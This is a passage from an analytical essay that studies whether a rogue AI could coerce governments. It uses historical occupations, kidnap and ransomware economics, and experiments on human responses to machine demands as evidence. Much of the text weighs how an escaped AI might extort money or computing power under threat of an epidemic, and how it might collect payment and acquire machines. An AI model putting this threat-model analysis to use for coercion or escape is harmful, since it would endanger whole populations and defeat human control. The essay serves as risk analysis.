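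France is the clearest case. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government in office at Vichy under Marshal Philippe Pétain, and Germany charged it for the cost of the occupation. The charge was 400 million francs a day at first, far more than the occupation cost, and German agencies used the surplus to buy French goods. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II*, give these totals:

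| Year | Payments to Germany (billions of francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (part) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

The percentages are somewhat too high because official GDP left out a large black market. Even so, the total was more than France's entire 1939 GDP, adjusted for inflation. The figures that Occhino and colleagues cite imply that France alone gave Germany revenue equal to about 17% of what Germany raised by taxing its own people.

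French officials did nearly all the work of collecting what Germany demanded from France. Germany set the amount and left the French to decide how to raise it. Taxes covered roughly 30% of the French government's spending, and most of the rest came from selling bonds and creating money. Tax revenue rose from 14% of GDP before the war to 25% in 1943, because the economy shrank while people went on paying about as much in real terms. A tax on farm profits had brought in some 30 million francs, but after the government revised it in 1942, it brought in over a billion. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reports that until 1943 Germany administered France with fewer than 40,000 occupation officers, about one for every thousand French people, and that these officers were unfit or too old for other service.

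Germany governed its other western conquests in similar ways. Denmark kept its king, parliament and government, supervised by at most a few hundred German civilians. In August 1943 the Danish government resigned rather than accept German demands that included the death penalty for sabotage, but senior civil servants kept running the ministries without ministers until the war ended. In the Netherlands, the queen and cabinet fled to London, but the secretaries-general, the top civil servants in each ministry, stayed and took instructions from a German commissioner.

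### Why the officials stayed

In 1937 the Dutch government instructed its officials to stay at their posts during an occupation as long as their work helped the population more than it helped the enemy. An official could therefore keep issuing ration cards, believing that his own government wanted him to. The instructions gave him little help when the same office had to do something terrible. In 1941 Dutch municipal officials registered the country's Jews on German orders. The Germans later used the registers for deportations, and they killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands.

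Fear of something worse also kept officials at work. Yves Bouthillier, Vichy's first finance minister, thought that an accommodating French government would burden France less than direct German rule. He also hoped that controlling inflation would let France emerge from the war with a sound economy and a place in a German-led Europe. Occhino and colleagues conclude that much of the French political class saw collaboration as the lesser evil. Germany added to the pressure by holding about a million French prisoners of war.

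Often the two sides wanted the same thing. On 2 July 1940 the head of the French railways noted that both the French government and the Germans were keen to restart the economy. His staff needed wages, and French towns needed coal and food, so the trains would have run whatever he thought of the Germans. Habit probably mattered too, since a tax inspector in 1941 was sending similar forms to the same people as in 1939.

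These occupations are strong evidence that a coercer can collect a great deal without legitimacy of its own, though some people in the chain of command may still have needed it. White records in *The Long Shadow of Vichy* that the French parliament voted by 569 to 80 to give Pétain full powers, so a French official could tell himself that he was obeying a lawful French government. In Poland, Germany destroyed the existing state and ruled more directly. Liberman found that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war economy than Poles did, but their economies were also more productive, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to the way Germany governed.

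Dutch railway workers cooperated with the German occupiers until a rival authority told them to stop. For more than four years they kept the trains running, including those that carried Jews on the first part of the journey to the death camps. In September 1944 the Dutch government in London called a strike by radio to help the Allied advance, and about 30,000 railway workers stopped work. Germany brought in several thousand of its own railwaymen, who kept military trains running. It also blocked food shipments for some weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed around 20,000 people. The strikers knew that Allied armies were already in the country, but they still suffered terribly because liberation took another eight months.

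Vichy also found it harder to deliver workers than francs. When it began conscripting young men for labour in Germany in 1943, many went into hiding, and some of them joined the resistance. A tax takes a little from everyone and leaves people at home, and few people in France could have stopped the payments by themselves. The labour draft required each conscript to report to a particular station, so he could resist it by not turning up.

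### The Norwegian teachers

Norwegian teachers refused a government order and won. In February 1942 Vidkun Quisling, who headed a government under German control, ordered every teacher to join a new union that would help bring the schools into line with his fascist party. Most of Norway's roughly 12,000 to 14,000 teachers wrote to the authorities to refuse. They used the same short text and posted their letters at about the same time, so each could expect thousands of others to be taking the same risk.

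The government closed the schools, supposedly because of a fuel shortage, and large numbers of parents protested. In March the police arrested about a thousand male teachers. Several hundred were shipped to Kirkenes, in the far north, to do forced labour alongside Soviet prisoners of war. Most of the teachers who were still free refused to give in. The schools reopened without a working union, and by the end of the year the arrested teachers had come home. Quisling reportedly told a group of teachers that they had ruined everything for him.

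Gene Sharp, who wrote an early account of the episode, treated it as a model of nonviolent resistance. The teachers had several advantages. Quisling couldn't find thousands of replacements, and a teacher he forced back into the classroom would still decide what to say there. His party had little support, so hardly any teachers thought he had a right to give the order. The demand also concerned the central part of their job, whereas a clerk who processes a payment may feel that its purpose is not his concern.

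The outcome also mattered little to Germany, which mainly wanted Norway's ports, metals and fish, and a quiet country. The union was mostly Quisling's own project, and sending more teachers to camps would have caused trouble for little gain. If the order had been essential to the German war effort, the occupiers might have been willing to do far worse.

Norway paid for its occupation throughout. During the war, Time magazine reported figures that a British minister had read out in the House of Commons, mostly taken from German publications. They put Norway's payments at $320 million a year, or a little over $100 per inhabitant, which was about as much per head as France paid and about three times as much as Denmark did. Norwegians stopped the fascists from taking over their classrooms, but their central bank continued to supply the German army with money. An AI could likewise find it easier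 to get a government to pay for its servers than to get teachers to tell children that the AI deserves them.

### Disarming Iraq

Iraq faced a demand to change its policy but no occupying army. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. A ban on oil exports would stay in place until it complied, and American and British aircraft patrolled large parts of its airspace. A new body, UNSCOM, would inspect the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency would handle the nuclear work.

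Iraqi workers did much of the destruction while inspectors watched and counted. By UNSCOM's figures, the two sides together destroyed 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, some of them empty, and 690 tonnes of chemical agents. Other Iraqis hid equipment and documents from the inspectors. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were chasing trucks loaded with equipment for enriching uranium. That September, guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it wouldn't hand back documents it had found. One scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, buried plans and parts for a uranium centrifuge in his garden, where they stayed until 2003. He later said he had been ordered to bury them.

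Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme for four years, although inspectors were in the country throughout. The inspectors became suspicious partly because foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had bought tonnes of bacterial growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted putting the agents into weapons, and led inspectors to a large store of documents on Kamel's chicken farm.

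The inspectors eventually accounted for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and poor records, so it couldn't prove its account when it finally told the truth. UNSCOM had to dig up fragments and count them, and American and British officials continued to suspect that Iraq had kept some of the missing weapons.

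Iraqi leaders also had reason to doubt that further honesty would help them. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States didn't agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Her statement was a public example of the assurance dilemma. Iraq also complained that the inspectors were spying, and in early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before four days of American and British bombing, and didn't return for almost four years.

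After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group to find out what weapons Iraq had had. The group reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock of chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme that year. It found no sign that Iraq had started making either kind of weapon again after the inspectors left, though it believed that Saddam meant to restore some of these capabilities once sanctions ended. Iraq had also developed missiles that flew somewhat further than the permitted 150 kilometres.

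Iraq had done most of what the Security Council demanded, and it left most of that in place even when nobody was checking, partly because of sanctions and a shortage of money. Yet the United States and Britain invaded, largely on the stated ground that Iraq still had banned weapons. An AI that relied on incomplete monitoring could make the same mistake and carry out its threat against a government that had done what it asked.

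### What an AI could match

An AI could easily check a transfer of computing power, because it would notice at once if the machines slowed down. MICUM could count coal trains almost as easily. Checking that a government was keeping a hands-off guarantee would be much harder, since the AI would need to know that nobody was secretly looking for its weapon or planning to cut its power. The inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem, even though they could enter buildings, take samples and question scientists face to face. An AI might read many messages, but people who knew this could meet in person and keep their plans on paper.

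The AI would also need some way to punish individuals. Occupiers could fine, expel, imprison or shoot the people who obstructed them without punishing their neighbours. An AI would have to ask the government to arrest an obstructive technician, and the police would have to be willing to do it. Vichy's police carried out many arrests that the Germans wanted, but in Denmark the Germans came to distrust the police so much that they deported about 2,000 officers in September 1944. Punishment was also less effective when people were united. The French expelled whole families from the Ruhr and still got very little coal.

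Leaving a recognised government in office is the advantage an AI could copy most easily, since it has no obvious reason to remove one. It could also ask for far less than Vichy France handed over, which was more than a third of French GDP. If the United States spent $30 billion a year on machines for the AI, that would be about 0.1% of its GDP. If a concession on that scale failed, it would probably be because particular people refused to do the work, or because the government had lost its authority by agreeing.

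A government that gave in to an AI could quickly lose its standing as the rightful authority. The German government in 1923 and the Dutch government in 1944 could each start a mass refusal to cooperate because people saw them as the rightful authority, even though foreign troops were in control. In a country threatened by an AI, a supreme court, a regional governor or a group of ministers who had resigned might try to do the same. Officials would then have to decide whose orders were lawful. An occupier can arrest such rivals or drive them abroad, but an AI would depend on the government to deal with them, and the attempt might well divide the police and the army.

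Occupiers also had their own workers. France could send railwaymen into the Ruhr, and Germany could send them to the Netherlands. These men were too few to run a whole economy, but they could keep the most important trains moving while local railwaymen were on strike. An AI with no workers of its own would have nobody to send to a data centre whose staff had walked out.

Occupiers could visibly reward compliance. After its defeat by Prussia and the other German states in 1871, France paid an indemnity of five billion francs, about a quarter of a year's GDP. Occhino and colleagues note that France finished paying ahead of schedule, partly with money borrowed abroad. German troops left in stages as the payments arrived, so each instalment freed some French towns. An AI could not reward compliance this way because it has no occupying troops to withdraw.

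Many of the officials who served the occupiers also expected life to go on afterwards. The Ruhr mine owners wanted to still have their mines when the French left. Bouthillier hoped for a tolerable place for France in a German-run Europe. An official might cooperate with an AI for a similar reason, but only if she thought it would always need people, or would at least leave them in peace.

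## How ransom payments are collected and blocked

Occupiers could put soldiers in the railway stations and arrest anyone who got in the way. Kidnappers and computer criminals usually have no such control over the people they extort, and nobody thinks they have a right to the money, but many victims still pay. These criminals are probably the closest existing match for an AI coercer that wants a transfer. They are a poorer match for one that wants a law repealed or a promise kept for years, because they usually ask one family or company for one payment.

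### Why kidnappers usually get paid

When professional insurers and negotiators handle a kidnapping for ransom, the hostage has a roughly 97.5% chance of coming back alive, according to The Week's *The weird world of kidnapping insurance*. That rate is surprisingly high, because the family has to pay before it gets the hostage back, and the kidnapper could keep the money and ask for more.

In *Governing kidnap for ransom* (2016), the economist Anja Shortland describes the insurers at Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, as a private regime that governs the kidnap-for-ransom trade. In an article for SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, she writes that about 20 underwriters dominate the business worldwide and share information. They provide their clients with professional negotiators, who bargain slowly so that kidnappers don't come to expect larger ransoms. Lloyd's can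 exclude any insurer that breaks the common rules, according to an extract from her work in Boing Boing's *How Lloyds of London solved the precarious market for kidnapping ransoms* (2016). Most kidnappings end with a payment of thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

The insurers need rules because each would otherwise be tempted to overpay. In an invented example, one insurer can end a case early by paying $100,000 more than usual, which saves it $200,000 in other costs. The larger payment attracts new kidnappers and raises later ransoms, and this costs $1 million, split equally among 20 insurers. The first insurer bears $50,000 of that cost and comes out $50,000 ahead, while the group as a whole loses $900,000.

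The same arrangement gives both sides a reason to keep their word. A kidnapper deals with any one foreign family only once, but the insurers and negotiators return to the same region and remember which groups released their hostages. Foreign firms in dangerous places also often pay a local armed group or clan elders for protection. These protectors lose income if the firms leave, so they have a reason to restrain kidnappers who cheat. Shortland points out that such an armed group can choose whether to protect a firm's staff or kidnap them.

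Governments handle ransoms worse than private insurers do, at least when terrorists hold the hostages. Shortland, in *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market*, notes that government negotiators have no obvious budget limit and often want a quick settlement. No international body stops one government's payment from raising the price for the next. The same problem would arise if an AI made demands of several governments. A government that conceded early to protect its own population might well encourage the AI to ask the others for more, and no equivalent of Lloyd's could exclude that government.

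### A credible threat that earned nothing

In March 1984 kidnappers took Katsuhisa Ezaki, president of the Japanese confectioner Glico, from his home. They demanded a billion yen and 100 kilograms of gold, but he escaped after three days. A group calling itself the Monster with 21 Faces then announced that it had put cyanide in Glico's sweets. Shops took them off the shelves, and Glico's sales collapsed. The group moved on to other food companies, including Morinaga. That October, poisoned Morinaga sweets turned up in shops with labels warning people not to eat them, and no one is known to have died.

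Many people believed the threat and acted on it at great expense, but as far as anyone knows, the group never collected any money. Companies prepared cash and sent couriers with it, sometimes with a police officer posing as an employee. Someone then had to pick it up, and the police could watch for that person. In one attempt, the group seized a young couple and forced the man to fetch the money while it held his girlfriend. The police caught him and found he was another victim. In August 1985 the group announced that it was giving up. The police never identified any of its members.

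The case shows that a company can agree to pay and have the ransom packed, yet hand over nothing because nobody collects it. One theory at the time was that the group instead made its money by betting on falls in the companies' share prices, which would have required no cooperation from the victims, but nobody has proved it. An AI that demanded gold bars would find collection much harder than the gang did, because it would have no members to send to look at the pickup point.

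### What cryptocurrency removed

*Ransomware* is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An early example had the same weakness as the Japanese gang. In 1989 thousands of people received floppy disks with a program that hid their files and displayed instructions to send $189 to a post office box in Panama. The police soon traced the disks to an American biologist, Joseph Popp.

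Today's gangs demand cryptocurrency, usually bitcoin, which people can send to each other without a bank. Nobody has to collect the money in person, and the gang can stay in a country that won't arrest it. Shortland says in King's College London's *From Somali pirates to ransomware* that Russia regards such gangs as "just internet startups".

A ransom payment still depends on people. In May 2021, for example, a gang called DarkSide broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline down, and its chief executive, Joseph Blount, authorised a payment of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The unlocking tool the gang sent in return was so slow that Colonial also had to rely on its own backups.

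Bitcoin transactions are public, so FBI agents could follow the money from one address to the next. They had also obtained the private key (in effect, the password) to the address where most of it ended up, though they have never explained how. In June they seized 63.7 bitcoin, about 85% of the ransom. The price of bitcoin had fallen, so this was worth $2.3 million, roughly half of what Colonial had paid.

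A manager like Blount is only the first person involved in paying a ransom. Victims often hire a negotiator, even when the gang uses an AI system for some of the negotiation. An insurer may have to approve the amount, and an exchange has to sell the bitcoin. Any of them can refuse or delay, and some have interests of their own. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a ransomware negotiator and a manager at an incident-response firm with carrying out attacks themselves, and both pleaded guilty. Insurers have also been less disciplined with ransomware than with kidnapping. According to King's College London, they paid the first, small ransoms without question to get their clients back to work.

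Someone has to turn the gang's bitcoin into money it can spend. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025 and that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that the companies behind stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, often freeze funds when they learn that criminals are using them. Most ransomware payments are still in bitcoin, which has no issuer that could freeze them.

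### How many victims pay

Chainalysis found about $820 million in ransomware payments in 2025 (The Record, *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*). Chainalysis expects that figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, just as its 2024 total grew from $813 million to $892 million. A competitor, TRM Labs, put the 2025 total at around $850 million (Crowdfund Insider, *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated*, 2026). These totals are probably too low because tracing firms count only what they can prove (Marrinan, 2026).

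Payments stayed roughly level while the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half, and Chainalysis concluded that only 28% of victims paid in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figure for 2024 as 63.8%, which would be a startling fall in one year. The number of attacks comes largely from websites where gangs list victims to pressure them, and gangs can invent or repeat entries. One gang published a batch in July 2026 that apparently consisted of old cases, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). If a third of the attacks claimed in 2025 were false or repeated, the share of real victims who paid would be 42% rather than 28%.

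Coveware, which helps victims respond to attacks, reports on its own clients instead. The table combines its quarterly reports with figures it gave to the press. The payment sizes for 2025 are calculated from the percentage changes Coveware published a quarter later.

| Quarter | Clients who paid | Clients who paid when the attackers had only stolen data | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
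| July–September 2025 | 23% | 19% | about $377,000 | about $140,000 |
| April–June 2026 | 19% | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| July–September 2026 | Slightly over 20% | Slightly more than in the previous quarter | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) explains that the average ransom payment jumped in spring 2026 mainly because a few law firms paid very large sums to keep their clients' secrets private.

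Both companies have a commercial interest in these numbers. Chainalysis sells tracing services, and Coveware belongs to Veeam, which sells backup software that helps victims refuse to pay. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by another security company, found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid. Coveware's lower figure includes cases in which the attackers encrypted nothing. DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) describes a count of 1,748 cases since 2018 in which the victim's decision became public. Of these victims, 244 (14%) paid, but victims who pay have more reason to keep quiet.

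Fewer than half of victims now seem to pay, and perhaps far fewer. In the public cases, the median demand was $700,000 among victims who refused and $250,000 among those who settled. This fits the idea that coercers fail by asking for too much, although the larger demands may also have gone to larger organisations with better backups.

### Paying for a key and paying for silence

In exchange for money, ransomware gangs offer a key that unlocks the victim's files and a promise not to publish stolen data. The victim can test the key, and once the files are unlocked, the gang can't use the same encryption to demand more money. Victims have become much less willing to pay for the promise, which they can never verify because the gang can keep a copy of the data.

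The clearest evidence comes from CL0P, a gang that has repeatedly found a flaw in a widely used business program, stolen data from many of its users at once, and demanded money from each of them. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign (2021), close to 20% in the second (early 2023), and about 2.5% in the third (a few months later). Coveware recorded no payments in the fourth (2024). The fifth (2025) involved more sensitive data, and victims couldn't easily tell what CL0P had taken, but it still did very badly. Coveware thinks companies had learned that paying did little for them. It didn't free them from the duty to report the breach or stop people from suing them.

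Events have supported their scepticism. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. In the same month, a partner of the ALPHV gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical claims and whose parent company paid $22 million. ALPHV's leaders apparently kept all the money and disappeared. Their unpaid partner still held the data and took it to another gang, which demanded a second ransom. In June 2026 the software company Klue reportedly paid one group not to release stolen data, but another group then appeared with samples of it. A Coveware specialist told ASCII.jp (2026) about a victim who had paid eight times.

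Even a gang that means to keep its promise of silence may be unable to. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that a 2026 leak of internal messages from the gang that had targeted the law firms identified several victims who had paid so that nobody would find out. This is involuntary defection by the coercer, and an AI might have the same trouble if its copies or helpers could act on their own.

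An AI's promise to hold back an epidemic is more like a gang's promise not to publish stolen data than like a decryption key, since the AI would keep the means to break it. But Coveware's 15% is a poor estimate of how often governments would give in, because a company whose data leaks faces only lawsuits and embarrassment. The Berlin state government refused to pay 30 bitcoin, and the gang published about 5.8 terabytes of its data, Help Net Security reports, but a government would probably be less firm about an epidemic. The decline in the share of CL0P's victims who paid may be a better guide. About a quarter paid in the first campaign and almost nobody did by the third, but governments would have no experience of this kind when they met the first AI coercer.

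### Sanctions and payment bans

A ransom helps the victim who pays it and harms later victims. Lloyd's deals with this through its own rules, and governments have tried to do so through law. In 1991 Italy began freezing the assets of kidnap victims' families so that they couldn't pay. Kidnappings fell, but the police were also getting better at catching kidnappers, and some families probably paid in secret.

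The United States has no general ban on paying ransoms, but it does forbid payments to people and groups under sanctions. In guidance issued in 2021, the Treasury warned that victims can be liable even if they don't know who attacked them. The warning also covers insurers, negotiators and financial firms that help with a payment, which makes them cautious because gangs change their names and attackers rarely identify themselves. The Record reports that in 2025 American and European authorities also sanctioned or charged companies that rent servers to the gangs. Some American states, including North Carolina and Florida, go further and forbid their public bodies to pay.

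Britain plans a wider ban, which is not yet law. The Cabinet Office's press release *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (3 December 2026) says that the government will ban ransom payments by schools, councils, hospitals and operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. Other companies could still pay, according to Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils*, but medium and large ones would have to report an attack within 72 hours and say whether they had paid. Organisations that broke the ban could face fines or other sanctions.

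The measures are to go into the National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* notes that the government gave no timetable and didn't say how it would enforce the ban. The announcement also left out an earlier proposal to make companies outside the ban notify the government before paying. Officials meant to publish the wider plan on 9 December, after several delays that Martin (2026) describes in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*.

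In theory, a ban strengthens victims by making it harder for them to give in, which should discourage attackers. That depends on ministers upholding the ban even when an attack forces a hospital to turn patients away. Jen Ellis, a security consultant quoted by Eastern Eye, doubts that the ban will stop attacks unless it is much broader. James Neilson, a security company executive, told Infosecurity Magazine that many public bodies already had policies against paying, and that gangs would probably turn to organisations outside the ban. He also worried about victims who obeyed the law and then faced months of disruption.

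A ban on ransom payments would be much harder to maintain if an AI were threatening to kill a large part of the population, because the government that had to enforce the ban would itself be the target and could quickly make an exception. A ban could matter more if the AI secretly approached a bank or a cloud company, because the managers could say that the law left them no choice, and they would have to explain a large payment to someone.

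Sanctions in their present form might not apply to an AI. In 2022 the US Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a program that mixes cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. An appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody could own or control the unchangeable code at the centre of the program, so it wasn't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year. American sanctions are largely designed to block the property of foreign people, organisations and governments, and an escaped AI isn't obviously any of these. A legislature could quickly change the law to cover AIs.

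### From digital money to machines

Digital money is the concession that needs the fewest people to deliver. A finance ministry that already held bitcoin could send it with the approval of a few officials, and the AI could receive it without help. The government might also order the people who would normally trace and freeze the money to leave it alone. But foreign governments and companies might not follow those orders. A stablecoin issuer abroad could freeze a payment made in its tokens, and an exchange abroad could refuse to handle the bitcoin.

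Thieves with enough support can get past such obstacles. North Korea stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, roughly 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen that year (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). It is also good at laundering what it steals. But as a state, North Korea has territory where foreign police can't arrest its hackers, as well as embassies, trading companies and a population to use what it buys, all of which an AI on rented servers would lack.

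If an AI wanted to spend $30 billion a year on machines, all the money Chainalysis traced to ransomware gangs in 2025 would cover about ten days of that spending. The $82 billion that criminals laundered that year suggests underground networks could handle more, but that total came from a great many transactions, and far more people would notice one enormous payment that every government was watching.

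The AI would then have to find sellers. Renting server time may require little more than an account, but a data centre of its own requires land, a building, chips and a grid connection, which can take years to get. An AI can't legally be the owner the land registry has to record or the customer the utility has to bill, so a person or company would have to hold the property for it. That owner could sell the site, go bankrupt or change its mind. A court could also seize the property as the proceeds of a crime.

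A chip supplier that knowingly accepts extorted money may be committing money laundering, and it could lose both the chips and the payment. Its government could promise not to prosecute, but a later government might not keep that promise, and a supplier with customers in several countries would have to consider the risk of prosecution in each. The AI could pay above the market price to compensate for the risk, and some sellers would accept.

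A government could remove many of these obstacles by buying the machines itself and letting the AI use them. An AI might therefore do better to demand computing power than money, even though people would still control the machines and could switch them off.

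## Experiments on how people respond to demands from machines

Victims of kidnappers, ransomware gangs and occupying armies know that the demands come from people. A demand from a machine might provoke more resistance or less. Researchers have tested this in laboratories and online. Their experiments can show whether people resent unfair treatment from a machine as much as from a person, and whether they follow its orders and accept its decisions as readily. But the volunteers usually had only a few dollars or pounds at stake and were free to leave, so none of the experiments measures how people would respond to a machine that threatened to kill them.

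### Unfair offers from computers

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people reject offers of about 20% of the total roughly half the time, often because the offer makes them angry. The game resembles coercion in that the responder can refuse only by leaving both sides worse off.

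In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they accepted or rejected offers to split $10. Each participant first met ten supposed partners, then received ten offers attributed to them and ten attributed to a computer. The researchers had secretly made the two sets identical. Participants accepted every even split, but they rejected offers of $1 or $2 significantly more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a part of the brain associated with anger and disgust.

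Later experiments mostly found the same pattern, but less clearly. In *Money talks*, participants rejected 34% of offers from people and 18% of offers from computers. *I'm Worth More than That* found a weaker gap, which was statistically significant only for moderately unfair offers. *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity* found more rejections of unfair offers from people, but whether unfairness made the difference depended on the statistical method. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game*, where the proposal also set the share of a third player who had no say, responders accepted 52% of offers from people and 53% from computers. People probably tolerate unfairness from a computer a little better than from a person, but the difference is small enough to disappear when the game changes.

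*Money talks* also varied the stakes. When more money was involved, participants rejected 38% of unfair offers instead of 56%. If that pattern continued up to a threat of mass death, very few people would refuse an AI merely because its demand was insulting. But an official might well refuse because she feared further demands, and a one-round game can't measure the effect of that fear.

### Extortion in a repeated game

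In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can follow a rule that secures a fixed, larger share of whatever the two players earn above 1 point each per round. Researchers call such a rule extortionate, although the player following it makes no explicit threat.

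One extortionate rule starts by defecting. After a round in which both players cooperated, it cooperates with probability 0.692. If only the other player cooperated, it cooperates next time with probability 0.538, and if the other player defected, it always defects. Suppose the other player cooperates every time, and let *x* be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates in the long run. Then

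*x* = 0.692*x* + 0.538(1 − *x*), so *x* ≈ 0.636.

The victim averages 3 × 0.636 = 1.91 points a round, and the extorter averages 3 × 0.636 + 5 × 0.364 = 3.73. If the victim always defects, both average about 1 point a round. A victim who cared only about her own score would therefore comply, because complying raises her average by about 0.9 points, even though it raises the extorter's by about 2.7, three times as much.

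In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Germany play 60 rounds each, with each point worth ten euro cents. Every student played against a computer program without being told so. Half faced extortionate programs and half faced generous ones, which reward cooperation but aren't designed to finish ahead.

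Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against the extorters and 68% against the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extorter never cooperated. The extorters outscored their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. In the stronger versions of the two rules, the extorter earned 1.92 points a round and the generous program 2.37. Against the strong extorter, cooperating ten percentage points less often lowered a student's score by about 0.11 points a round and the program's by 0.29, so students were in effect giving up points to punish it.

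Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, ran a similar experiment with 256 students in China, using the stronger version of each rule. They told half of the students that their opponent was a fixed computer program, and half of the students played 500 rounds instead of 60. The more profitable rule for the program was:

| What the students knew | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
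|---|---|---|
| Opponent was a computer program | No significant difference | Extortion (2.94 points a round, against 2.26 for generosity) |
| Not told what the opponent was | Generosity | Generosity |

Among students who played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a program, cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first hundred rounds to 76% in the last hundred. By the end, the extorter averaged slightly more than the 3 points that constant mutual cooperation would have given it. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing their opponent was a program became less cooperative with the extorter as the game went on.

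People gave in to a machine that exploited them, but only after long experience with it. An AI might not have to wait for people to learn, since it could state its terms. The extortionate version also won partly because the generous version did badly. The students who knew about the program cooperated at about the same rate with both versions over 500 rounds (68% and 65%), and the generous version bears most of the loss when its partner defects.

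Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine. But they had told the students in their experiment that the program was fixed, so refusing to cooperate couldn't change its behavior. Refusing an AI that learns from experience might make it lower its demands, which gives people a reason to resist that the students didn't have.

Refusal doesn't always make an extorter back down, even a human one. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus for outscoring their partners. When these players turned to extortion, their partners often defected, at a cost to themselves, but the extorters didn't become more cooperative. An AI bargaining for its survival would also have something at stake beyond the exchange, and might be just as unwilling to back down.

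Being able to replace the victim also helps an extortioner. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied groups in which the stronger player could have a weaker one replaced. Stronger players who extorted earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. An AI that could take its offer to another country would have similar leverage over the first government it approached. It would have little leverage over a data centre's only experienced cooling engineer, who would be hard to replace.

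### Does it matter whether a person profits?

The computer in Sanfey's experiment did not benefit from the money, so rejecting its offer punished nobody. That alone might explain why people accepted more of its offers than of those made by humans. *There's Something about a Fair Split* reports an experiment in which a computer sometimes chose the offer for a human proposer, who still kept the larger share. Responders rejected 33.2% of unfair offers when the person had chosen freely and 30.5% when the computer had chosen, so who chose the offer made little difference when a person still got the money.

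Experiments on giving also suggest that the recipient matters. According to *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, more than 160 studies have examined how people cooperate with machines, but the studies differ greatly in what happens to the machine's earnings and what they tell participants about it. The paper compared these arrangements in an online experiment with 1,198 participants. In one task, participants decided how much money to send to a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* reports that people were almost twice as willing to share when a person received the machine's earnings as when they were told nothing about the earnings.

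People may therefore resist less when a machine exploits them and no person gains, but they also seem less willing to do the machine a favour. An AI coercer needs both tolerance and active help. Lower resentment might help it get a guarantee that people will leave it alone, but indifference to its interests could make staff less willing to stay late on a Friday to fix a server it depends on.

More recent work gives little support to the idea that people readily excuse unfairness in a language model that represents somebody. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people to judge decisions that a language model made on someone's behalf. They considered it just as appropriate to reject a low offer from the model as from a person. When the other side had no chance to reply, they found a low offer from the model less acceptable than one from a person. However,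 participants only gave opinions about what is appropriate and had no money to turn down.

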